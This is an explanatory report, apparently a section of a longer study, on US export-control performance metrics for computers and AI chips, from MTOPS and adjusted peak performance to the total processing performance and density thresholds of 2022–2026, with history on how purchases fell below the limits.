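Officials can raise a threshold that has become too low for the computers on the market, but a higher threshold does not help if the formula ranks computers incorrectly. Suppose an ordinary server and a vector supercomputer both have a CTP of 100,000 MTOPS, but the supercomputer runs weapons simulations three times as fast. Any CTP threshold would restrict both or release both, so officials could not release the server without also releasing the supercomputer.

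In December 1997, officials, academics and industry representatives met to assess CTP. They found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by up to a factor of two. They still considered CTP effective for single processors but recommended reviewing any metric every two years.

By 2000, the experts GAO consulted no longer considered MTOPS ratings a useful measure of performance. They thought the ratings depended too heavily on clock speed and did not account for the time a processor spends fetching data from memory or from other processors.

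Multimedia instructions made the ranking worse. Manufacturers had added circuits to cheap processors that perform several operations on short numbers at once, for video and sound. Because CTP counted these operations, it overstated the scientific speed of such processors by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It arguably understated the speed of vector supercomputers in comparison. The calculation had also become so complicated that experts sometimes could not agree on the answer, even when they had confidential design details.

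For computers joined by an ordinary network, CTP counted only the fastest one, and clusters exposed the weakness of this rule. By May 1999, advisers to Commerce knew of clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set for tier 3 countries in August 2000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

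The figure of 70,000 probably overstates the performance of clusters. Livermore's analysis put their performance at no more than about a third of that of the best parallel computers with separate memories. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but officials at Los Alamos said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Some programs did not divide into parallel parts, and buyers still needed traditional supercomputers to run them. The industry sold about 300 of these supercomputers a year, which was few enough to control.

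Commerce's advisers looked for a replacement for CTP. One proposal would have required a licence for any computer with eight or more processors. That threshold would not have had to change as chips got faster, but the advisers found no agreed definition of a processor. They rejected another measure, based on electrical power and the size of the box, because two equally fast computers could get different results. The Defense Department was considering a limit on the rate at which data moved between processor and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data than CTP.

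In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy carried out a new assessment using benchmark tests. They concluded that the government could still control a small class of special-order machines, mainly vector supercomputers and clusters with proprietary links, if it had a formula that identified them. The United States and Japan proposed adjusted peak performance to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously that December.

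### How adjusted peak performance works

Adjusted peak performance (APP) is a weighted sum of the peak rates at which a computer's processors do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion operations per second after weighting. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each processor, count the floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that it can complete in one clock tick. An instruction that multiplies and adds counts as two.
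2. Multiply this count by the clock speed to get the peak rate, R.
3. Multiply R by a weight, W, of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other processor.
4. Add up the results:

**APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ**

APP drops most of CTP's calculation, including the word-length adjustment, the credit for fixed-point and logical operations, and the coefficients that fall as the number of processors grows. A processor without 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has a rating of zero, however fast it is at other work.

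The Sun Fire T2000 server shows the effect of leaving fixed-point speed out of APP. Its chip had eight cores for fixed-point work, but they shared one floating-point unit, and each had to wait 26 clock cycles for an addition. The unit therefore produced at most 8/26 of a result per cycle. At 1.2 billion cycles per second, the server's APP was 0.00011 WT. CTP would also have counted the eight cores' fixed-point speed.

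Under the rule, a vector processor needs built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. The multimedia circuits of 2006 fell well short of this, so ordinary chips got the lower weight.

APP kept CTP's distinction between ordinary networks and specially designed links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2006 guide treated Ethernet as an ordinary network, along with InfiniBand and Myrinet, which were faster industry-standard links that scientific clusters often used. If a system used proprietary links, such as SGI's NUMAlink, the exporter had to count every processor.

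### The reasons for the weights

A vector processor is weighted at 0.9 and an ordinary processor at 0.3, so the vector processor counts three times as much at the same peak rate. The guide traces the 0.9 to the share of peak speed that vector supercomputers had reached on programs that mattered to the government. The Bureau's rule also mentions results from the Linpack benchmark. It says the 0.3 roughly approximates how other fast computers compared with vector machines over a representative range of programs.

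The weights thus reintroduced benchmarks in a limited way. The government ran the tests itself and turned the general result into two constants, so exporters could still calculate a rating from a data sheet. However, every ordinary processor got the same weight, even though their efficiency varied widely, according to the rule itself. According to the guide, better software alone can double the speed of some programs.

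It also calls APP a "not to exceed" value, as it did with CTP. This is wrong for ordinary processors, whose peak rate is multiplied by a weight of only 0.3. A program that uses half of the peak rate performs 67 percent more operations per second than the APP figure.

### A worked example

The guide rates two kinds of computer built from AMD's Opteron processors. Each processor performs one multiplication and one addition in each of its 2.6 billion clock cycles per second, so its peak rate is 2 × 2.6 billion = 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. The weighting factor for non-vector processors such as the Opteron is 0.3, so each processor's APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.

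| Computer | Processors | Peak rate, teraflops | APP, WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 4 | 0.021 | 0.00624 |
| 256 servers linked by Ethernet | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3, with proprietary links | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1.60 |

The cluster and the Cray have the same peak rate, but the Cray's rating is 256 times as high. The Cray's better links help only some programs, so the gap mostly reflects what the government thought it could control.

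Data sheets were not enough for computers with chips whose circuits the customer could rearrange, because the number of operations per clock tick depended on the design the customer loaded. SRC Computers found by experiment that one such chip could do up to 50 floating-point operations per tick, and the guide used that figure.

### The level of 0.75 weighted teraflops

The general threshold changed from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 WT on 24 April 2006. The new threshold is equivalent to a peak rate of 2.5 teraflops for ordinary processors or 0.83 teraflops for vector processors. A computer like the Cray XT3 would exceed it with its 481st processor. The Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer with an APP of 0.0163 WT per processor, would exceed it with its 47th.

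The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the level partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest systems. It also considered which machines the Departments of Defense and Energy bought for their own research.

The new threshold relaxed the controls, since every computer within the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was also within the new limit of 0.75 WT, as were some faster ones. The Bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months. That meant six fewer applications, so the old threshold had evidently required licences for only about one computer sale a month.

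There was no fixed conversion rate between the units. For several lower thresholds, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old figure, calculated its APP and rounded up. The results were not always consistent. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while a limit of 28,000 MTOPS became only 0.002 WT.

In 2006 the Bureau moved the CTP formula from the computer category of the control list to the electronics category, where some entries for microprocessors and related technology still used it.

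APP corrected much of the ranking, but the threshold was still a fixed number. The Bureau warned that the drop in applications might shrink as faster systems reached the market. Its guide described a hypothetical future server with four ordinary processor chips and four coprocessors, each with 64 floating-point engines. The coprocessors supplied almost nine-tenths of the server's 0.35 WT rating. Three such servers joined by proprietary links would have exceeded the new threshold.

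## Total processing performance, performance density and bandwidth in AI chip rules

Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, but AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers. Training a neural network largely consists of multiplying tables of numbers, which can usually be rounded to 16 bits, or even 8, with little harm. A chip can therefore be very fast at AI and have a low APP. When the US government restricted AI chips in 2022, it wrote a new test for them and kept APP for whole computers.

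### The October 2022 test for chips

Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It created an entry for AI chips in the control list, numbered 3A090. A chip fell under the entry only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation and added up over the whole chip, came to 4,800 or more.
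- **Links:** the chip could exchange data with other chips, apart from its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, or 1,248 trillion on 4-bit integers. The product is 4,992 in all three cases.

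The limit on links reflected how companies train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after each step, so slow links leave the chips idle. The A100 can exchange a total of 664 gigabytes per second, with 600 over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, and 64 over the standard connection to the rest of the computer.

The A100 exceeded the processing limit by 4 percent, and its NVLink rate exactly matched the bandwidth threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials very probably had this chip in mind when they chose the figures.

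The entry covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the control by keeping either number below its limit. A chip with ten times the A100's arithmetic speed and links of 599 gigabytes per second would have been outside the entry. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links.

### Supercomputers by speed and volume

The 2022 rule also defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. The volume equals that of 400 cabinets, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

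This definition governs how a buyer uses goods. An exporter who knew that a part was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the part would not otherwise have needed one. In October 2023 the Bureau extended the rule from China and Macau to the other countries under a US arms embargo.

The A100 can do up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a system needs at least 5,129 of them to reach 100 petaflops. If half of those chips are in another building, outside the volume limit, neither half qualifies. The limit was probably meant to separate a single machine from computers scattered across a network, a distinction that was based on the type of link in earlier metrics.

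Neither figure covers 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a system built from chips that do little else could be excellent for AI and still not meet the definition. One company also pointed out in its comments on the rule that an exporter cannot rely on what a customer says at the time of sale, because the customer can quietly add other suppliers' parts later and exceed the threshold.

### How to calculate total processing performance

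The processing test of 2022 depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define. Commenters complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. In October 2023 Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old product with total processing performance (TPP), keeping the figure of 4,800:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**, added up over all processing units on the chip

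MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, D = A × B + C, which is the basic step in matrix multiplication. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The operations per second on a data sheet normally include this 2 already, so an exporter who starts from that figure should not double it.

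The bit length used to calculate TPP is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a unit multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit number, the length is 16. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit running total, but the size of that total does not affect TPP.

A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit inputs has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. If it can also do 320 trillion on 8-bit inputs, its TPP in that mode is 2 × 320 × 8 = 5,120, and the exporter has to use the higher figure.

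TPP is a peak rate, so the exporter must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Some chips can skip some of the zeros in a table of numbers, which lets the manufacturer advertise up to twice the speed. For these chips, however, TPP uses the speed for dense tables, where the chip skips nothing. If the faster speed counted, the A100's 16-bit rate would give a TPP of 9,984.

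Many AI chips contain several dies, the separate pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins in one package. The chip's TPP is the sum of the dies' TPPs. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that the exporter has to count everything mounted together, even separate packages on one circuit board. Splitting a large processor into several small packages on the same board thus does not avoid the limit.

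### Performance density and the two control bands

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon rather than lying flat on it as older, planar ones do. According to CSET, manufacturers typically use non-planar transistors in processes of 16 nanometres or below.

The applicable area includes the whole of each such die, with its caches, but not the stacks of memory packaged beside the processor. Enlarging a logic die to add cache therefore lowers the performance density, even though the extra cache may make the chip faster in practice. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable area, so the formula gives no density for it, and only the TPP limit of 4,800 clearly applies.

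The 2023 rule used the two numbers to define a stricter band, 3A090.a, and a lighter one, 3A090.b:

| Band | First way to qualify | Second way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800, with density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The bands overlap, since a chip above 4,800 can also have a density between 3.2 and 5.92, but such a chip belongs in the stricter band. For data-centre chips, the result is:

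| TPP | Density under 1.6 | Density 1.6 to under 3.2 | Density 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Neither | Neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Data-centre chips in the stricter band needed an ordinary licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse for China. For the lighter band, the Bureau created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It allowed exporters to send these chips to China after notifying the Bureau, which had 25 days to object.

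Joining identical dies in a package raises TPP but leaves performance density unchanged. Suppose a die has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 700 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.86. On its own, it falls under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. A package of two has a TPP of 4,000 and the same density, so it falls under 3A090.b. A package of three has a TPP of 6,000 and falls under 3A090.a.

### The sums for an A100

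The A100 has one logic die of 826 square millimetres, made in a 7-nanometre process with non-planar transistors. Its published speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations:

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density = 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

The chip falls in the stricter band on two separate grounds, because its TPP exceeds 4,800 and its density exceeds 5.92. Both margins are small. If Nvidia disabled 4 percent of the processing units, the TPP would fall to about 4,792 and the density to 5.80, which would put the chip in the lighter band. To leave the lighter band too, the chip would have to lose slightly more than half of its original speed, which would reduce its TPP to 2,399 and its density to 2.90.

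The lower limits of both bands exclude Nvidia's V100, from 2017. It does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 815 square millimetres, which gives a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45. A TPP limit of 1,600 alone would have covered it.

### Why officials added density

The Bureau wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched the restricted ones. If an A100 were divided into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, and an area of 275 square millimetres. But 300 of them would have the same total TPP as 100 A100s. Their performance density would still be 6.04, so the 2023 rule would put them in the stricter band.

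According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that alone would have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Performance density distinguishes newer chips from older ones because better designs and manufacturing fit more arithmetic into the same area. Newer chips also usually use less energy for the same work, which makes training cheaper.

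The density thresholds make it harder to substitute small chips for large ones but do not prevent it, because they do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. Dividing the A100 into four instead of three gives chips with a TPP of 1,248, which fall outside both bands whatever their density. A buyer could match the theoretical performance of 100 A100s with 400 of these chips, using the same total area of silicon. These chips would need four times as many connections, and each would need its own memory, so the cluster would probably be slower and more expensive.

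Performance density also replaced the limit on interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that interconnect bandwidth was no longer a criterion. In the rule itself, the Bureau told one commenter that it had kept this criterion in the revised 3A090, but the new text of the entry does not contain it. A limit of 150 gigabytes per second remained in 3A991, a much less restrictive entry.

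Removing the limit on interconnect bandwidth probably made sense. The Bureau had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 test could train AI models nearly as well as those that were, and CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the limit. But the change also meant that two chips with the same TPP and performance density were regulated the same way, even if one was much better suited to a large cluster.

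### Chips designed or marketed for data centres

A fast gaming chip can have the same TPP and density as an AI chip, because graphics also require a lot of parallel arithmetic. The 2023 rule therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more still fell under 3A090.a, but the exporter could use the notification procedure.

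A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a die of 500 square millimetres has a performance density of 6.0. If it is sold as a data-centre product, it needs an ordinary licence for China. The same chip in a gaming card may not need a licence under 3A090, provided it was actually designed for that market.

According to CSET, officials and export lawyers deciding whether a chip was designed for data centres would consider its hardware, such as a high-bandwidth socket for connecting chips, and what the manufacturer writes in data sheets and press releases. Neither is used to calculate TPP. An engineer can calculate TPP and density from a specification, but two officials might disagree about whether a company designed a chip for data centres, because that depends partly on the company's intentions.

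The exemption also has a practical weakness, since a buyer can put gaming chips in a data centre. The Bureau apparently accepted this risk for chips with a total processing performance below 4,800, to keep the rule from covering more and more consumer products as they improved. It asked the public for better technical criteria for identifying chips unsuitable for training large models.

### Industry objections and the Bureau's answers

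Commenters on the 2022 rule asked how the new chip test fitted with APP, which then had a limit of 29 weighted teraflops (WT) for computers, soon to rise to 70. One commenter pointed out that a computer could exceed both limits and found no guidance on which applied. The Bureau replied that APP measures the combined performance of many chips, while the new test applies to a single chip. It added cross-references to the control list so that exporters could find every entry that applied to a product.

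Programmable chips were harder to rate, and one commenter suggested a manual. The Bureau and its technical advisers considered writing one, like the 2006 guide to APP, but the Bureau decided that simplifying the formula would be better. The definition of TPP is shorter, but it still requires a theoretical maximum. For a programmable chip, that maximum depends on the most demanding design that fits on it.

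One commenter objected that a civilian computer should not need a licence just because it contained a single restricted chip. The Bureau disagreed, since buyers could otherwise obtain the chips by ordering computers. It confirmed that the control was for general-purpose computers, so equipment such as a DNA sequencer would normally be classified elsewhere.

The Bureau received a warning that a Chinese company unable to import the chips could rent them in another country through cloud computing. In 2023 the Bureau wrote that it shared this concern and asked for suggestions. Limits on remote access followed three years later.

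Factories that make chips for other companies also have trouble applying the metric. CSET points out that they lack the technology to calculate TPP and performance density from a customer's design files and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. The 2023 rule gave them a simpler warning sign, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended 3A090.a itself. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips from designers without approved or authorized status are in the stricter band and meant for data centres, unless specified evidence shows otherwise.

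### Why memory speed matters for running a model

TPP measures arithmetic, which is often the main limit on training. Running a finished language model is different because the chip does little arithmetic with each parameter it reads from memory. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, usually one after another. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training, and it uses each one for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

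A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 2,039 gigabytes per second.

| Step for one token | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 70 ÷ 2,039 seconds | 34 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 140 billion ÷ 624 trillion seconds | 0.22 milliseconds |

The chip can produce at most 29 tokens per second for a single user. Reading from memory takes about 150 times as long as the arithmetic, so doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would almost double its output, while doubling its TPP would hardly increase it.

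A company that serves many users at once can use the chip more efficiently, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With 50 users, the reading still takes 34 milliseconds, while the arithmetic rises to 11 milliseconds. With more than about 150 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In practice, the chip also has to read stored results from each user's conversation, which adds to the load on memory, especially when conversations are long. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so they need less reading and less arithmetic.

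Training depends less on memory speed because the chip processes many tokens together, as it does when reading a user's prompt. A limit on TPP therefore restricts training more than it restricts running models. Nvidia's H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but almost twice its memory speed, so on this estimate it would produce text for a single user almost twice as fast.

### Limits on memory since December 2024

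In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that manufacturers place right beside the processor. Chinese firms that designed their own AI chips had been able to buy these stacks separately. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thought that including this memory would close off possible ways around the rules.

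The new entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For example, a stack of 100 square millimetres exceeds the limit if it delivers more than 200 gigabytes per second.

Complete AI chips with fast memory but modest processing performance could still fall outside the bands. In April 2025 the government notified Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. According to the company's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Bureau had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion eighteen months earlier. The government did not add a bandwidth threshold to the control list for this requirement.

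A published limit on memory speed for complete chips came in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for restricted chips going to China or Macau. It now considers applications case by case if the chip meets both of these conditions:

- TPP is less than 21,000.
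- Total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM, or dynamic random access memory, is a computer's ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it. Total memory bandwidth includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Exporters may leave out memory that the chip reaches over its links only if they count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, so a designer cannot lower both figures by moving memory further away.

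The limits are again close to real products. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify:

| Chip | TPP, from published speeds | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, larger version | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit. Unlike in 2022, lowering one measure is not enough if the other is still over its limit. A chip with a TPP of 10,000 still faces a presumption of refusal if its memory bandwidth is 7,000 gigabytes per second.

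This policy sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but applicants must report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the peak power consumption. They must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch.

The policy also uses TPP to limit quantities. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Because the calculation covers one product at a time, it effectively limits the number of units. If American customers have received 200,000 units of a chip, up to 100,000 can go to China and Macau.

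Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory has to confirm that the chips perform at or below the figures in the application, and it may do this by testing a sample. In 1988, Bailey and colleagues wanted independent laboratories to run their benchmarks, which timed a set of scientific programs. The new laboratories check chips against a specification instead. They can measure memory bandwidth fairly directly, but a theoretical arithmetic peak is harder to confirm because real programs rarely reach it.

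### Adding up TPP across a data centre

Limits on individual chips do not restrict how many a buyer can use together. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing, addressed this by adding up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the exporter had to send the Bureau a certificate from the buyer before certain shipments above 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,700 A100s.

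The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), the chipmakers' trade group, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that officials had written it without formal consultation. It also rejected the government's assurance that most AI technology would be unaffected. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

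That rule, in force since 19 November 2026, introduced a limit on the total TPP that a data centre can provide to certain companies before chip exports to it need a licence. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

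Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total also covers linked data centres, which share resources and balance their work as one system. Two sites that each provide 7 million TPP to Chinese companies exceed the limit only if they are linked. As with linked processors in the 1980s, the rating depends on how closely the parts work together, so operators may have an incentive to keep their sites separate.

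The change partly reversed a long-standing position. In January 2009 the Bureau concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule still applies through controls on the hardware. A data centre that begins providing computing capacity above the limit after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

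### The rules in December 2026

The two bands of October 2023 remain the basis for classifying chips, and later rules have added to them:

| Subject | Metric and limit in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chips, stricter band | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with density of 5.92 |
| Data-centre chips, lighter band | TPP of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with density of 3.2 |
| Other chips | TPP of 4,800 |
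| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
| Case-by-case review for China and Macau | TPP under 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Remote access through data centres | More than 12 million TPP in total |
| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet |

The chip controls apply to China and several dozen other countries. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. It is unclear whether the requirement Nvidia received for the H20 in April 2025 still applies separately, because the January 2026 policy does not mention it.

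The limit on remote access could still change. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million figure and the method for adding up linked sites. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers.

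## How products were designed and sold to fall below the thresholds

A threshold restricts only what its metric measures, so buyers can often get much of the restricted performance from products rated below the limit. Since the 1990s, buyers and sellers have been able to do this by dividing a purchase into parts, joining many small machines, cutting the one feature that a rule measured, or designing a chip to fall just below several limits at once.

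Many products fell below a threshold without being designed to. In 1987 India asked for a Cray XMP-24, a supercomputer with two processors, which US officials considered too sophisticated. India settled for the single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* (1987). Cray had not designed the smaller model for India and already sold it elsewhere. Tech Monitor reported that when officials raised the processing data rate (PDR) limit for China to 550 million bits per second, most of Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers and most Unix workstations came within it.

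A manufacturer may deliberately slow a computer for reasons unrelated to export rules. A mailing-list recollection, *The VAX 8800 was also the advent of the DEC BI bus*, describes how DEC slowed one VAX so that it could sell a version at a lower price. Instead of designing a new processor, its engineers added do-nothing instructions to the existing processor's built-in control program.

There is no firm evidence that any named manufacturer of the 1980s or 1990s chose a processor count, clock speed or configuration because of PDR or composite theoretical performance (CTP), though some may have done so without saying it publicly. The best available figures come from a 1999 report by a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox. In the chapter *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, the committee found that 77 percent of the fast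 American computers reported as exported to China over about a year were rated below 4,000 MTOPS, while the limit for civilian buyers was 7,000. If manufacturers had been designing for that limit, more of the machines should have been just under it. But exporters did not have to report computers below 2,000 MTOPS, so the figures would not reveal designs aimed at that lower level.

### Splitting a purchase and upgrading later

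A computer's CTP reflected its configuration at export. Many computers in the 1990s had empty processor slots, so a buyer could import a modest machine and add processors later.

The Bureau of Export Administration dealt with part of this problem in its February 1994 rule. Under a standing permission called General License GFW, exporters could ship computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS, and components for them, to many countries without an individual licence. China was excluded, and the limit for some other countries was 500 MTOPS. Exporters could not use this permission for anything they knew would raise a computer to the supercomputer level, then 1,500 MTOPS, or make a supercomputer faster.

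Suppose a computer with shared memory uses processors of 200 MTOPS, each with a single computing element:

| Processors | Calculation | CTP, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 + 5 × 0.75 × 200 | 950 |
| 9 | 200 + 8 × 0.75 × 200 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 200 + 9 × 0.75 × 200 | 1,550 |

The restriction meant that an exporter needed an individual licence for the four extra processors if it knew what they were for. Otherwise, it could have shipped the six-processor computer and then the four processors under the general licence. A buyer could still get the processors by ordering them from another supplier and not disclosing their purpose. The restriction also had no wording on upgrades that brought a computer above 1,000 MTOPS but below 1,500, such as adding only three processors.

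By 1998 the rules for tier 3 countries, which included China and Russia, had a similar gap. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department ten days before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The Cox committee repeated a warning from a November 1998 Defense Department study that a buyer could let the seller notify Commerce of a system below 7,000 MTOPS, then add processors individually rated below 2,000 without anyone having to report them. For example, four 1,500-MTOPS processors with shared memory have a combined rating of 4,875 MTOPS, and adding four more raises it to 9,375.

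The Defense Department described a possibility, not an actual case. GAO had asked government agencies about such upgrades for its September 1998 report, and they provided no evidence that any country of concern had made one in violation of the rules. The report called covert upgrading possible "in theory". However, the government was poorly placed to detect it. Commerce had completed only one inspection in China under an agreement reached that June, and inspectors had no specific training in computers.

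In 1993 the American Electronics Association complained that mid-range workstations could easily be upgraded into supercomputers, like "a Lego set", by fitting a main circuit board with faster processors. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports the remark as part of the computer industry's campaign for looser controls.

GAO recommended that the government evaluate two remedies. One was to rate every computer at the highest performance it could reach with all its slots full. The other was to modify computers physically before export so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted level.

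Rating a computer by its full configuration would close the gap but burden ordinary customers. According to the Cox committee, some shared-memory designs could hold about 128 processors. If each processor is rated at 1,500 MTOPS, the full machine has a CTP of about 144,000. A customer buying only four processors, with a CTP of 4,875, would need a licence for a computer about thirty times as powerful.

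### Several machines for one site

A buyer could also order several complete computers. PDR had a cumulative rate that added up all the machines in one transaction, but CTP had no such total.

A sale to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory shows the effect of this omission. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from the American firm Silicon Graphics for the laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. According to Johnston, media reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, which was above the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers but within the limit for civilian ones. The company said it had not known the customer was a weapons laboratory. GAO later estimated that the laboratory could link the computers into a cluster of 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000.

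The sale went ahead without a licence because the exporter misjudged the buyer. But if the buyer had been a genuine civilian customer, the rules would have allowed it any number of these computers, although two or three together could exceed the civilian limit. The AI chip rules do more to address quantity. Exporters have to count all the chips on one circuit board together, and the licensing policy of January 2026 limits the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all units of a product shipped to China and Macau to half that of the units shipped to American customers.

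### Building from parts below the line

Buyers could make a cluster by buying ordinary computers, or just their processors, and connecting them, with no special product or cooperation from a manufacturer. In 1991 Bell had predicted that export controls would encourage foreign buyers to build such substitutes.

Some governments built computers from imported chips. India's Param series used American microprocessors, and US Energy Department officials believed it reached about 2,000 MTOPS, though India did not let them test it. In 1997 China unveiled the Galaxy III, also based on Western microprocessors. The Cox committee put it at 10,000 MTOPS, while GAO wrote that China had announced 13,000, which US officials could not confirm. Both figures are above 7,000 MTOPS, the limit for computers that China could import without a licence.

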